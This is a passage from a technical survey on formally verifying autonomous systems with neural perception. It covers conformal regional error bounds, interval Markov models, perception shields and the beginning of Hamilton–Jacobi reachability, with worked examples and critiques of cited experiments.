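$$\Pr(E_1 \cup \dots \cup E_M) \le \alpha_1 + \dots + \alpha_M = \alpha$$

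So with probability at least $1-\alpha$, every error in the run stays within the bound for the box the system is in. A trajectory can leave the worst-case reachable sets only if some earlier error exceeded its bound, so those sets contain the whole trajectory with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

With $\alpha$ = 5%, a union bound over 90 time steps would have given each step only 0.056%, whereas splitting $\alpha$ over seven boxes gives each box 0.71%.

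Unequal shares can do better still. Suppose the largest error per visit follows the magnitude of a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.02 m in one box and 0.2 m in another. Equal shares of 2.5% give bounds of 0.045 and 0.448 m. Giving the first box 0.5% and the second 4.5% changes the bounds to 0.056 and 0.401 m, so the larger bound falls by more than four times as much as the smaller one rises.

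### Choosing the regions

The position of the boundaries matters more than the number of boxes. In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, which describes an earlier version of the method, the widest reachable set on a hill-climbing benchmark was 0.230 with four boxes of equal size but 0.520 with five. With seven boxes, it was 0.203 when they were equal and 0.115 when they were optimised.

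Geng and colleagues look for the boundaries and shares that minimise

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \; \sum_{x_{j,t} \in S_i} \gamma^{t}\, w_i\, \eta_i$$

where $w_i$ is the number of recorded states in box $S_i$ and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. Every recorded state contributes the error bound of its box. Because $w_i$ counts the states that the inner sum already adds up, a box with twice as many states has about four times the weight. The factor $\gamma^t$ gives priority to early steps, since error that enters the reachable sets early grows for longer. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a state at step 20 has 12% of the weight of a state at the start. In the earlier experiments, adding this factor cut the widest set for seven boxes from 0.145 to 0.115 and nearly halved the verification time.

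The loss jumps whenever a boundary passes a recorded state, so gradient methods don't work, and Geng and colleagues use a genetic algorithm instead. It starts with 1,000 random sets of boundaries. In each of 100 generations, it keeps the better half and creates new candidates by combining and randomly altering the survivors.

### Taylor models and branches

The regional bounds go into Verisig, a tool that computes reachable sets for control loops with neural networks. Verisig represents each state variable by a Taylor model, a polynomial plus an interval that contains the approximation error. The lane car needs only a linear polynomial. Write the starting offset as $x = 0.5a$ and the perception error as $v = 0.1b$, with $a$ and $b$ between −1 and 1. The next offset is then

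$$x - 0.4(x+v) = 0.3a - 0.04b$$

which has a range of ±0.34 m, the exact answer. The offset and the estimate both contain the symbol $a$, so the dependence between them is not lost, as it was in the crude interval method. For nonlinear dynamics the polynomial is no longer exact, and the interval grows to cover the difference.

Verisig treats the system with regional bounds as a hybrid system, which switches between modes. Each box is a mode with its own error interval $[-\eta_i, \eta_i]$. When a reachable set straddles a boundary, Verisig must compute each part separately, and the branches can multiply at every step. Geng and colleagues therefore set a maximum number of branches. Above that limit, the tool groups branches whose bounding boxes have nearby midpoints and replaces each group with one Taylor model. This model uses the group's average polynomial and an interval wide enough to cover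 every member's deviation from it.

For example, the branches $0.30a$ and $0.34a + 0.02$, with $a$ in $[-1, 1]$, have the average $0.32a + 0.01$, and neither differs from it by more than 0.03. The merged model $0.32a + 0.01 \pm 0.03$ ranges from −0.34 to 0.36, while the two branches together range from −0.32 to 0.36. Merging is sound whether or not the branches are similar, but it adds more unreachable states when they are less similar.

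### Two experiments

Geng and colleagues compared their bounds with those from a method by Cleaveland and colleagues that gives each time step its own error bound. They set both methods to 95% confidence and used 2,000 calibration runs and 2,000 test runs in each experiment.

In the mountain car benchmark, an underpowered car must first roll back up one slope to gain enough speed for the other. One network estimates the car's position from a 400 × 600 pixel image, and a second controls the thrust. The researchers trained the perception network on images of varying contrast but blurred the images in the recorded runs, which made the errors much larger in some positions than in others.

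In the second experiment, a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car took a corner using LiDAR. A network and a particle filter (an estimator that tracks many guesses of the state and keeps those that fit the measurements) estimated the car's distance and heading relative to a reference path. The car always steered fully left or fully right, depending on the sign of the estimated error. The analysis covered 50 steps, or five seconds.

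| Experiment | Error bounds | Total size of reachable sets | Test runs within the error bounds | Verification time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 7 regions | 4.360 | 95.2% | 256 |
| Mountain car | one per time step | 5.508 | 94.2% | 48 |
| Racing car | 9 regions | 2.456 m² | 97.5% | 213 |
| Racing car | one per time step | 2.469 m² | 94.6% | 196 |

The table gives the smallest sets that each method achieved. On the mountain car, the regional bounds made the sets 21% smaller but took five times as long to verify. The sets were smaller than every time-based result when there were four or more regions, but larger than all of them when there were two.

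Geng and colleagues describe the reachable sets as significantly smaller in both experiments, but the difference for the racing car is 0.5%. Only one of the twelve regional configurations they tested gave smaller sets than the best time-based result. The regional bounds do better on the car's distance from the walls, which matters more for safety. With nine regions the computed sets stay 20.95 cm away, compared with 19.99 cm for the best time-based result. Unequal shares reduced the total size in all but one comparison, by at most 4%.

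The coverage figures also show how conservative the union bound is. When different runs violate the bounds in different regions, the failure probabilities add up and coverage is close to 95%, as on the mountain car. Coverage is higher than necessary when the same runs violate several bounds. This probably happened with the racing car, where Geng and colleagues also attribute the excess to the union bound. The time-based figures of 94.2% and 94.6% are consistent with that method's guarantee, which is marginal and allows such deviations with samples of this size.

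For the racing car, most branches came from the steering rule rather than from the regional boundaries. Whenever the set of possible errors contains zero, the car may turn either way. The limit on branches therefore had a large effect:

| Maximum number of branches | Total size of reachable sets (m²) | Verified distance from the walls (cm) | Time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.885 | 8.99 | 49 |
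| 50 | 3.063 | 19.92 | 74 |
| 100 | 2.614 | 20.95 | 109 |
| 300 | 2.456 | 20.95 | 213 |
| 500 | 2.446 | 20.95 | 336 |

The distance stops improving at 100 branches because the car is closest to the walls just after the corner, before most of the branching. An engineer who needs only that distance can halve the computing time.

### Do the data support the bounds?

Choosing regions to make the errors look small and then calibrating on the same runs would give bounds that are too tight. Geng and colleagues avoid this by using separate runs for the two steps. For the mountain car they used 500 runs to choose the regions and 1,500 to calibrate the bounds, and for the racing car they used 1,000 for each. Selection can still bias the bounds if an engineer computes a certificate for each number of regions from two to seven and keeps the one with the smallest sets, because this favours bounds that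 happen to be too low. The engineer can prevent this by fixing the number of regions in advance or dividing $\alpha$ among the attempts.

Each region also needs enough data of its own. With $\alpha$ = 5% split equally among seven regions, each region needs at least 139 runs through it for a finite bound. With exactly 139 runs, the bound is the largest error recorded in that region. If all seven bounds must also hold with 95% confidence for the particular calibration set, each region needs 690 runs.

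Runs that never enter a region can help meet this requirement. Such a run cannot violate the region's bound, so the engineer may give it a score of zero. Suppose 50 of 1,500 runs visit a region whose share is 1%. The bound is infinite if it is computed from those 50 scores alone, but using all 1,500 gives an equally valid bound that is finite, the 15th largest score.

Some boxes contain no data. The genetic algorithm ignores them, but the verifier needs a bound everywhere, because a computed set may enter any box. Geng and colleagues merge each empty box with the adjacent box that has the lowest error bound. This assumes that the network is as accurate in the unobserved states as in the best adjacent box, and so leaves out epistemic uncertainty where it is greatest.

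The probability in the theorem can still hold in this case. For a box fixed in advance, the chance that 1,500 exchangeable runs all miss it and the next one enters is at most 1 in 1,501. This chance is small because the system rarely enters the box under the recorded conditions, not because it perceives well there. If a strong wind or an unusual starting position pushes the vehicle into the box, no measurement supports the error bound used there. Similarly, the 95% is only an average over the starting states in the data, even though the reachable sets start from the whole starting region.

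A safer treatment is to count empty boxes as failures in a first computation. If the reachable sets never touch them, their error bounds don't matter. If the sets touch one, the engineer can collect data there or use the largest error that the network's output range permits. For the mountain car, whose positions run from −1.2 to 0.6, that error is 1.8.

Blur was new to the perception network, but the calibration runs included it, so the blurred images don't test robustness to unknown conditions either. The experiment shows that recalibration can cover a known change. The guarantee would again not cover a different kind of blur encountered in use.

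Like other conformal bounds, regional bounds treat aleatoric noise as if the worst error could occur at every step. This can cancel the benefit of using regions. Suppose the lane car's error in the outer region could reach 0.4 m instead of 0.25 m. The computed interval then never shrinks below ±0.4 m, so the smaller bound near the centre no longer helps, even if the real errors are independent noise and the car itself returns to the inner region.

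### Bounds from changes to the image

The bounds above come from comparing estimates with true values. Another approach computes how far the network's output can move when the image changes, without measuring its errors.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, consider every image that differs from the current one by at most a given amount. They compute an interval for each neuron, tighten the intervals by linear and mixed-integer programming, and obtain a range $[-\eta, \eta]$ for the change in the estimate. For linear dynamics $x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k + Ew_k$ with the control $u_k = K\hat x_k$, where $\hat x_k$ is the estimate and $w_k$ a disturbance in the set $W$, the reachable sets follow from

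$$X_{k+1} = (A+BK)X_k \oplus (-BK)[-\eta,\eta] \oplus EW$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means adding every element of one set to every element of the other. For the lane car without other disturbances, this calculation gave ±0.34 m.

They tested the first stage on a small network that decides whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. Over 100 images, the output could move by about 0.1 in either direction on average, and by 0.29 at most, while the outputs ranged from −0.09 to 1.19. They tested the reachability stage separately because, they said, suitable examples were lacking and the method's efficiency was limited.

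Wang and colleagues assume that the network is exactly right on the unaltered image, which excludes the error that matters most at the roadworks. A network that tracks the wrong line may do so on every similar image, and the computed range would then be narrow and centred on an estimate that is 1.2 m off. The method bounds sensitivity to small image changes, including sensor noise within the limit, but treats epistemic error as zero.

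Small limits on pixel changes also describe camera motion poorly, because turning the camera slightly can change every pixel. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) instead describe how each object in a simple scene moves with the state. For a pendulum, a range of angles becomes a range of rotations of the arm in the image. They bound each pixel by linear functions of the rotation, combine the bounds for all objects into one image, and propagate the combined bounds through the controller network and the dynamics. The resulting sets contain every state the simulated system can reach.

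This analysis includes the actual network, so the result already accounts for any wrong output the network gives for a rendered image. That leaves no epistemic uncertainty about the network's behaviour on those images, but it is still uncertain whether real images look like the rendered ones. Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that real use would need a further guarantee for this. Bounding the images of a two-link arm took 26 seconds per step at 100 × 100 pixels, and the sets became looser with longer horizons and, in general, with higher resolutions.

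If an object's shape is known exactly, geometry can give an error bound without calibration runs. Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) do this for flat objects such as traffic signs and runway markings in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*. They derive the object's image from the camera's parameters and train a network with a proven bound on its position and orientation error. The proof requires a calibrated camera, a fully visible object, poses within a stated range, and different images for poses that differ by more than a tolerance. It also requires that the real black-and-white image differ from the calculated one by only a limited number of pixels. The bound covers aleatoric pixel noise up to that limit, but the assumptions exclude epistemic uncertainty about other differences, such as a partly hidden or damaged sign.

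### When the computation fails

The most common symptom is a reachable set that grows until it fills the state space. In the earlier mountain car experiments, a single error bound for all positions gave a set 0.939 wide on a track 1.8 long. The cause may be the error bound or the tool's over-approximation, and an engineer can find out which by simulating the system with the error held at its permitted extremes. If the simulated runs reach the edges of the computed sets, the bound is too wide for this controller, and only better perception, narrower regional bounds or a different controller will help. If the runs stay far inside, over-approximation is the likelier cause, and splitting the starting set or using higher-order polynomials may solve the problem.

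An infinite regional bound means the region has too few runs for its share of $\alpha$. The engineer can collect more runs there, increase its share or merge the region with another. Merging is justified if the combined region has enough data from both parts, but not if one part has none.

If the computation does not finish, the branches are usually multiplying faster than the tool can merge them. Lowering the limit on branches can help it finish, but the sets may then become too large to prove anything, as happened with a limit of 25 for the racing car. Discarding only branches that lie entirely within another avoids this problem. On the mountain car with seven regions, it cut the average computing time from 11,605 to 5,249 seconds without enlarging the widest set. A more aggressive version took 3,096 seconds but widened that set from 0.115 to 0.154.

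An unjustifiably small bound in a region with no calibration runs produces none of these symptoms. It makes the sets smaller and the computation faster, so the engineer has to look for it by counting the calibration runs in every region the reachable sets enter.

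## Interval Markov models of perception

The set-based methods of the previous section assume that the worst permitted error can occur at every step, even if it is rare. One can instead measure how often each error occurs and calculate the probability of failure from those frequencies. The frequencies come from limited data, so they are uncertain too. An interval Markov decision process (IMDP) accounts for this by letting each transition probability between its finitely many states lie anywhere in an interval. The probabilities describe the aleatoric uncertainty, and the widths of the intervals describe the epistemic uncertainty.

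### Clopper–Pearson intervals

Suppose the lane car's recordings include 100 independent frames with an offset between 0.2 and 0.3 m, and the network makes a large error in 3 of them. The obvious estimate is 3%, but the true probability may well be 1% or 6%. For $n$ large errors in $m$ independent frames, the Clopper–Pearson interval $[l, u]$ solves

$$\sum_{i=n}^{m}\binom{m}{i}\, l^i(1-l)^{m-i} = \frac{\alpha}{2}, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{m}{i}\, u^i(1-u)^{m-i} = \frac{\alpha}{2}$$

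If the true probability were $l$, a count of $n$ or more would have probability $\alpha/2$. If it were $u$, a count of $n$ or fewer would have that probability. The interval $[l, u]$ contains the true probability in at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of datasets, however small the dataset or rare the error. Intervals based on a Gaussian approximation can contain it less often than that, especially when errors are rare.

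For 3 large errors in 100 frames, the 95% interval for the error rate is 0.6% to 8.5%, and for 300 in 10,000 it is 2.7% to 3.4%. The extra data make the interval about eleven times narrower, but the estimate stays at 3% because the network does make large errors that often.

The difference grows over a run. The chance of at least one large error in 20 independent steps is $1-(1-p)^{20}$, which is 46% for $p$ = 3%. At the upper end of the interval, it is 83% with 100 frames and 49% with 10,000. An engineer with 100 frames can therefore improve the bound a great deal by collecting more, but one with 10,000 needs a better network or a more tolerant controller to improve it much further.

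### Finding the worst case

In a Markov model, the next state depends only on the current state and action. In *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) describe an IMDP as a contest with an adversary called nature. At each step, nature may pick any transition probabilities that lie in their intervals and add up to 1.

For a perception system, let $o$ be the network's output in state $s$, with a probability $p(o)$ that lies in a known interval. Let $N(s,o)$ be the set of states that may follow. Let $V_k(s)$ be the lowest possible probability of staying safe for $k$ more steps. It is 0 for states in the failure set, and $V_0$ is 1 everywhere else. For the other states,

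$$V_{k+1}(s) = \min_{p}\; \sum_{o} p(o) \min_{s' \in N(s,o)} V_k(s')$$

The outer minimum covers the uncertain probabilities. The inner one covers the loss of detail from grouping many exact states into one.

Suppose that in 100 frames the lane car's network made 92 small errors, 5 medium ones and 3 large ones, and that the worst-case probabilities of staying safe afterwards are 99%, 90% and 20%. The 95% intervals for the probabilities of small, medium and large errors are 84.8–96.5%, 1.6–11.3% and 0.6–8.5%. To find the minimum probability of staying safe, we give every outcome its lower limit, which uses 87.1% of the probability, and assign the remaining 12.9% to the worst outcomes first. Large errors reach their upper limit of 8.5%, medium errors get the rest, which brings them to 6.6%, and small errors stay at 84.8%. The probability of staying safe is then 91.7%, compared with 96.2% at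 the point estimates.

This filling rule avoids a search through the extreme distributions that nature might choose. In a family of examples from Bahmani and colleagues, the number of these distributions grows exponentially with the number of possible successors, and is already 2,772 for 11 successors.

The model also allows the probabilities to change each time the system returns to a state, although the true probabilities are fixed. This can only lower the computed probability of staying safe, so the result is conservative but still sound.

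### A guarantee for the mountain car

Peper and colleagues built such a model for the mountain car from the previous section. They added Gaussian noise to the images and gave the controller the exact velocity as well as the estimated position. It chooses between thrust to the left, thrust to the right and no thrust. The method has five steps:

1. Divide the state space into tiles. Positions from −1.2 to 0.6 in steps of 0.05 and velocities from −0.07 to 0.07 in steps of 0.005 give 36 × 28 = 1,008 tiles. Sort the position errors, which range from −0.5 to 0.5, into bins 0.1 wide, with 11 labels from −5 to 5.
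2. Place the car in each tile and record 100 images with the network's estimates.
3. Compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for each error bin in each tile.
4. For each pair of tile and error bin, pass the corners of the corresponding box through the controller and the dynamics. Every tile in the resulting range is a possible successor.
5. Give the model to PRISM, a model checker, which computes the lowest probability that a finite model satisfies a stated property.

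If every interval contains the true probability, the real system is one of the systems the intervals allow, so it is at least as safe as the worst of them. Suppose that all the intervals are simultaneously correct for at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of datasets, and that PRISM finds a worst-case probability of safety of $1-\beta$. The nested guarantee from the section on certificates then follows as a theorem, with these values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

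The mountain car model had about 23,000 transitions and took about five minutes to build on a laptop. Peper and colleagues computed the probability of reaching position 0.45 within 200 steps and reported 0.9991 for two starting states: position 0.2 with velocity 0.07, and position 0.3 with velocity 0.06.

However, these starting states hardly test the perception, because both are close to the goal, with the car moving towards it at or near top speed. Under the benchmark's standard equations of motion, the car reaches 0.45 within four steps even if the controller applies full thrust in the wrong direction throughout. Starting at the bottom of the valley, where the car has to swing back and forth, would be a much harder test.

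In their other, more informative experiment, a simulated agent has to come within 2 units of a waypoint at (10, 10) in fewer than 100 steps without hitting walls at 12. It knows its own position but gets only a noisy estimate of the waypoint's. With 576 tiles and 200 estimates per tile, the guaranteed probability of success was 69% starting from (0, 0) and 84% starting from (7.5, 7.5). In a comparison with simulated runs, the guaranteed probability was 58% and every run succeeded in all four test sets from the same environment, so the bound was correct but loose.

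Much of this looseness comes from the tiles. In both experiments, only about a fifth of the transitions out of a state in the model also occurred in the real system. Smaller tiles help. In a separate test, the guarantee rose from 3.6% with tiles 1 unit wide to 69.5% at 0.75 and 99.98% at 0.5, while the checking time only doubled, from 7.8 to 15.4 seconds. (The main results also used tiles 0.5 wide but never exceeded 84%, so other settings must have differed as well.)

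### Checking the proof against the algorithm

The theorem assumes that all the intervals are simultaneously correct with probability $1-\alpha$, but the algorithm does not ensure this. It divides $\alpha$ by 11, the number of error bins, which corrects only for the intervals within one tile. The mountain car has 1,008 tiles, and at $\alpha$ = 5% each can have up to a 5% chance of containing a wrong interval, so on average up to 50 tiles could contain one. Dividing $\alpha$ by the total number of intervals, 11 × 1,008 = 11,088, would fix this.

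| Number of intervals that must hold together | Upper limit for 3 errors in 100 | Upper limit for 300 errors in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5% | 3.4% |
| 11 (one tile) | 11.5% | 3.5% |
| 11,088 (all tiles) | 18.7% | 3.9% |

The full correction raises the calculated chance of at least one large error in 20 steps to as much as 98% with the 100 images per tile that Peper and colleagues used, but barely changes it with 10,000.

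Errors that never occur in the data are a second problem. The algorithm computes an interval only for error bins that appear in a tile's recordings. If the model leaves out the other bins, it assigns them zero probability. But an error with a true probability of 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 images, so many such errors could be missing across 1,008 tiles. The Clopper–Pearson method also gives an interval for a count of zero, with a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit of $1-(\alpha/2)^{1/m}$, or 3.6% for 100 images at 95% confidence.

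Bahmani and colleagues show that lower limits of zero on transition probabilities change the analysis of properties over unlimited time, because nature can then remove a transition. For a fixed number of steps, the recursion above works whether or not the lower limits are zero.

The paper's worked example also contains a mistake. One tile has four recorded errors, with one in bin −1, two in bin 0 and one in bin 1. The text divides these counts by the number of bins, 11, which gives frequencies of 9%, 18% and 9% that sum to only 36%. The correct divisor is the number of samples, 4, which gives 25%, 50% and 25%. The pseudocode uses the number of samples, so the mistake seems to be confined to the example.

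The successor computation can also miss reachable states because it checks only the corners of each box. This is sound if the next state changes monotonically across the box, but with a neural controller it may not. For example, the controller may choose thrust to the right at every corner and no thrust somewhere in between. Peper and colleagues found that their model covered 100% of the real trajectories they compared it with, which is reassuring but does not prove that it covers other trajectories. Bounding the controller's output over the whole box with a set-based method would fix this problem.

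### Errors that last for several frames

The model redraws the environment at every step, so errors in successive frames are independent given the state. This can make a system look safer or more dangerous than it is. Suppose 3% of all frames contain a large error, and the lane car leaves its lane only after five such frames in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance of this in 20 frames is at most $16 \times 0.03^5$, or about 4 in 10 million. If the errors instead all come from the 3% of drives in low sun, where the network is wrong in every frame, 3% of drives fail. If a single large error is enough to cause a failure, the chance of failure in 20 frames is 46% with independent errors but still 3% with the low-sun errors.

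*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) measured a similar effect for TaxiNet, a Boeing network that estimates a taxiing aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. The network classified the heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. Watson and colleagues built a separate Markov model for each kind of lighting and a third from the pooled images, in which the lighting effectively changes at random between frames. They computed the worst-case probability of straying too far from the centreline within 40 steps, for an aircraft with at least a 90% chance of starting centred and straight.

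| Lighting | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Redrawn in every frame | 30.7% |

An airport that relied on the pooled figure would greatly underestimate the risk in the dark. Confidence intervals around the pooled probabilities would not correct this, because with enough data they would converge on the wrong model.

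Separate models remove this error for conditions that engineers have identified and labelled. Watson and colleagues can also bound the risk when nobody knows the order of the conditions. They look for a property of the starting distribution that every 20-step block preserves, whatever its lighting, and for a bound $\epsilon$ on the failure probability of any block that starts with this property. The probability of a failure in $k$ blocks is then at most $1-(1-\epsilon)^k$ for every possible order. However, their models use point estimates, which account for aleatoric uncertainty but not for the epistemic uncertainty from limited data. Each model could use intervals instead, but this would require collecting enough images in each condition. Neither separate models nor intervals help with a cause of error that nobody has labelled, such as the yellow marking at the roadworks.

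### Conservative perception models

Even correct intervals describe only the average over a tile, and a car may spend its time in the part where the network performs worst. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, address this problem for an emergency braking system. The system's network reports only whether there is an obstacle ahead, so each distance range needs only one interval, for the probability of detection. They divide $\alpha$ by the number of ranges so that all the intervals hold simultaneously with confidence at least $1 - \alpha$.

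Next they fit a logistic regression, a smooth S-shaped curve, to the detection probability as a function of the state. The difference between the curve's highest and lowest values within a range shows how much the probability changes there, so they widen the interval by this amount on both sides.

Wide ranges contain many frames but need a large extra allowance, and narrow ranges have the opposite problem. In the simulated test of Cleaveland and colleagues, the true detection probability at distance $x$ is $1/(1+e^{0.1(x-35)})$, which is 50% at 35 m. Suppose there are 100 frames per metre, and the network detects the obstacle in half the frames of each range centred on 35 m. Without the correction for several ranges, the intervals are as follows:

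| Width of range | Frames | 95% interval for the average | Change within the range | Final interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1,000 | 47–53% | 24.5 points | 22–78% |
| 1 m | 100 | 40–60% | 2.5 points | 37–63% |
| 0.1 m | 10 | 19–81% | 0.2 points | 18–82% |

The best width is in the middle. More data would shift it towards narrower ranges.

Cleaveland and colleagues also tested the method in Carla, with the object detector YOLO11 and a parked car as the obstacle. They drove towards the car 500 times at a constant 6 m/s, which gave 181,000 labelled frames. To estimate the true risk, they then ran the braking system 500 times from a distance of 50 m at 20 m/s. Of these runs, 330 ended in a collision, so the true probability of a collision lies between 62% and 70% with 95% confidence. A system that crashes this often could not be certified as safe, but the test does show whether the computed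 bounds are valid.

The full method gave an interval that contained the measured risk at every range width tested. Without the allowance for change within a range, the interval contained the measured risk only for narrow ranges. A model that used point estimates missed the measured risk at every width. Confidence intervals taken directly from the logistic regression worked almost perfectly in the simulated test, where the true curve is logistic, but failed for narrow ranges in Carla, where it is not.

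The guarantee assumes that the fitted curve changes at least as much within each range as the true probability does. A logistic curve in one variable only rises or only falls, so if reflections made the detector fail only between 20 and 22 m, the curve would smooth over the dip and the allowance would be too small. Cleaveland and colleagues say that the assumption largely held in their case studies and leave its theory to future work. The analyst does not know how the network behaves between data points, and the method handles this part of the epistemic uncertainty by assumption.

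Frames from the same drive may also be correlated, but the Clopper–Pearson method treats all frames as independent. At 6 m/s, each drive contributes about nine frames to a range 5 m wide, or roughly 4,300 over all 500 drives. If the nine frames from one drive nearly always give the same result, the data are equivalent to only 500 independent frames, and the interval should be about three times as wide. Using one randomly chosen frame per drive in each range would avoid the problem.

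### Shields that track a set of beliefs

The controllers considered so far respond to one estimate at a time. A vehicle can do better by combining its observations over time, and it can use the intervals both while driving and in a proof done beforehand. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses the intervals in a safety filter, called a shield. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a Markov model in which the controller sees only observations that depend on the hidden state. In the paper's interval version, the dynamics are known exactly, and each probability of an observation given a state lies in a Clopper–Pearson interval.

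Their statistics avoid two of the problems described above. The correction covers every pair of state and observation, and an observation that never occurred in a state still gets an upper limit above zero. Unlike the conformal bounds discussed earlier, the probabilities remain valid when a new controller visits some states more often than the old one did, because they are conditional on the state. This holds exactly in a finite model. In a model made from tiles, it also requires the network to behave similarly throughout each tile.

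The shield starts from a list of the actions that would be safe in each state if the state were known. As the vehicle drives, the shield tracks all the beliefs (probability distributions over the hidden state) that are compatible with the observations and the intervals. It permits an action only if every such belief assigns probability at least $\beta$ to the states where the action is listed as safe.

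Their two-state example works like this for a car whose road ahead is either clear or blocked. Suppose the probability that it is clear lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The network reports "clear" with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 if the road is clear, and between 0.2 and 0.4 if it is blocked. After such a report, Bayes' rule gives a lowest and a highest belief of

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.4} = 0.54, \qquad \frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2} = 0.87$$

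If driving on is safe only when the road is clear, the shield permits it at $\beta$ = 0.5 but blocks it at $\beta$ = 0.6.

With more states, the exact set of beliefs becomes too complicated to compute after a few observations. Scarbro and Mangal enclose it in a simpler set, which they call an envelope, by keeping only a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each state. They find each bound by solving a linear program.

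Their guarantee is nested in the same way as the one for the mountain car. Suppose a listed action keeps the system in the safe region with probability at least $\gamma$ per step. For at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of datasets, the system stays safe for $H$ steps with probability at least $(\beta\gamma)^H$, provided that the shield always has an action to permit. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0.95$, the strictest setting in their experiments, this bound falls to 36% after 20 steps. Guaranteeing 99% over 20 steps would require a $\beta$ of 0.9995, and a shield that strict might permit almost no actions.

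They compared the envelope with a shield that tracks a single belief based on point estimates. One benchmark was a model of TaxiNet with 16 states and 16 possible observations. The other was a model of a robot avoiding obstacles on a grid, with 50 states but only 3 possible observations. A run counts as stuck if the shield blocks every action. For each shield, the table shows the value of $\beta$ with the fewest failures in 200 runs. The observation probabilities were either random within their intervals or chosen to cause as many failures as possible, and stayed fixed throughout each run.

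| Benchmark | Observation probabilities | Single belief: failed / stuck | Envelope: failed / stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | random | 35.5% / 15.5% | 25.5% / 21.5% |
| TaxiNet | worst found | 37.5% / 14.0% | 27.0% / 34.5% |
| Obstacles | random | 16% / 52% | 6% / 80% |
| Obstacles | worst found | 12% / 56% | 8% / 78% |

The envelope failed less often in every row, although the difference in the last row is within sampling error. On the obstacle grid, it did so mostly by stopping, and only 14% of runs finished safely in either case. Stopping may be acceptable for a robot on a grid, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop. In a separate TaxiNet test, a shield based on conformal prediction failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%, compared with 32% and 46% for the envelope.

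### Growth in the number of states

All of these methods need a finite model, and each state variable multiplies the number of tiles by its number of bins. The mountain car has two variables and 1,008 tiles, which took 100,800 labelled images at 100 per tile. A lane-keeping model with offset, heading, speed and road curvature, at 30 bins each, would have 810,000 tiles and need 81 million images at the same rate. Halving the width of every bin would multiply both figures by 16. Separate models for night and rain would multiply them again.

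A shortage of images is likely to limit the analysis before computing time does. Peper and colleagues nevertheless name scalability as the most obvious limitation of their method, and for nonlinear systems they had to balance tiles that were too coarse to prove anything against models that were too large to check. Watson and colleagues reduce the computing time for long runs by summarising each 20-step block as a matrix once and then multiplying the matrices. Computing all the summaries for TaxiNet took 80 seconds, whereas PRISM needed 482 seconds for a single sequence of 64 blocks. This does not make models with more variables easier to check.

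The shield reaches its limit much sooner because it must solve at least two linear programs per state after every observation. Scarbro and Mangal could run the envelope with 16 and 50 states but found it impractical with 82 and 344. A version that needs less computation, tracking 500 sampled beliefs, ran on all four benchmarks, but it may miss the most dangerous belief and has no proof of safety. On the largest benchmark with random observation probabilities, it got stuck in every run and so never failed.

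As future work, Peper and colleagues suggest using larger tiles in regions where little changes, which would reduce the number of states. They also propose replacing the separate count in each tile with a Gaussian process over the whole state space, so that images from one tile help estimate the network's errors in neighbouring tiles. This would take far fewer images, but it requires an assumption about how quickly those errors change between states. Cleaveland and colleagues make a similar assumption with their logistic curve, and a narrow band of bad reflections would violate both assumptions.

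## Hamilton–Jacobi reachability with an estimated state

An interval Markov model requires labelled images in every tile to count how often each error occurs. Hamilton–Jacobi (HJ) reachability usually also uses a grid of states, but it requires only a bound on the errors, so the grid can be much finer. For each state, it computes the smallest safety margin that the worst disturbance can force on the system. The standard theory assumes that the controller receives the true state. Researchers have adapted it to estimated states either by fixing the controller and bounding its perception error or by including the estimate and its uncertainty in the state.

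### The value function

Let $l(x)$ be the signed distance to the failure set, which is positive outside the set and zero or negative inside it. For the lane car, $l(x) = 0.9 - |x|$, the distance in metres to the lane edge. The value function is the smallest $l$ along the trajectory up to the time horizon $T$ when the controller $u$ tries to make it large and the disturbance $d$ tries to make it small:

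$$V(x,t) = \min_{d}\,\max_{u}\,\min_{\tau \in [t,T]} l(x(\tau))$$

The disturbance may react to the control applied so far but not to future control. It can force the system into failure from any state where $V(x,t) \le 0$, and these states make up the backward reachable tube.

In discrete time, the value with no steps left is $l(x)$, and each further step gives

$$V_{k+1}(x) = \min\{\, l(x),\; \max_u \min_d V_k(f(x,u,d)) \,\}$$

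The lane car's steering is fixed at a gain of 0.4, so there is no maximum over steering to take, and the perception error is the only disturbance. If the error can reach 1.2 m, the worst offsets from the lane centre are 0.48, 0.77 and 0.94 m after one, two and three steps. The value at the centre therefore falls from 0.9 to 0.42, 0.13 and −0.04 m. If the error stays within 0.1 m, the value never falls below 0.8 m.

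The continuous-time equation follows from taking a very short step $\Delta t$. The value after the step is approximately $V + \Delta t\,(\partial V/\partial t + \nabla V \cdot f)$, where $\nabla V$ is the gradient of $V$ with respect to the state. Substituting this into the recursion and subtracting $V$ leaves

$$\min\left\{ l(x) - V,\;\; \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + H \right\} = 0, \qquad H = \max_u \min_d \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d), \qquad V(x,T) = l(x)$$

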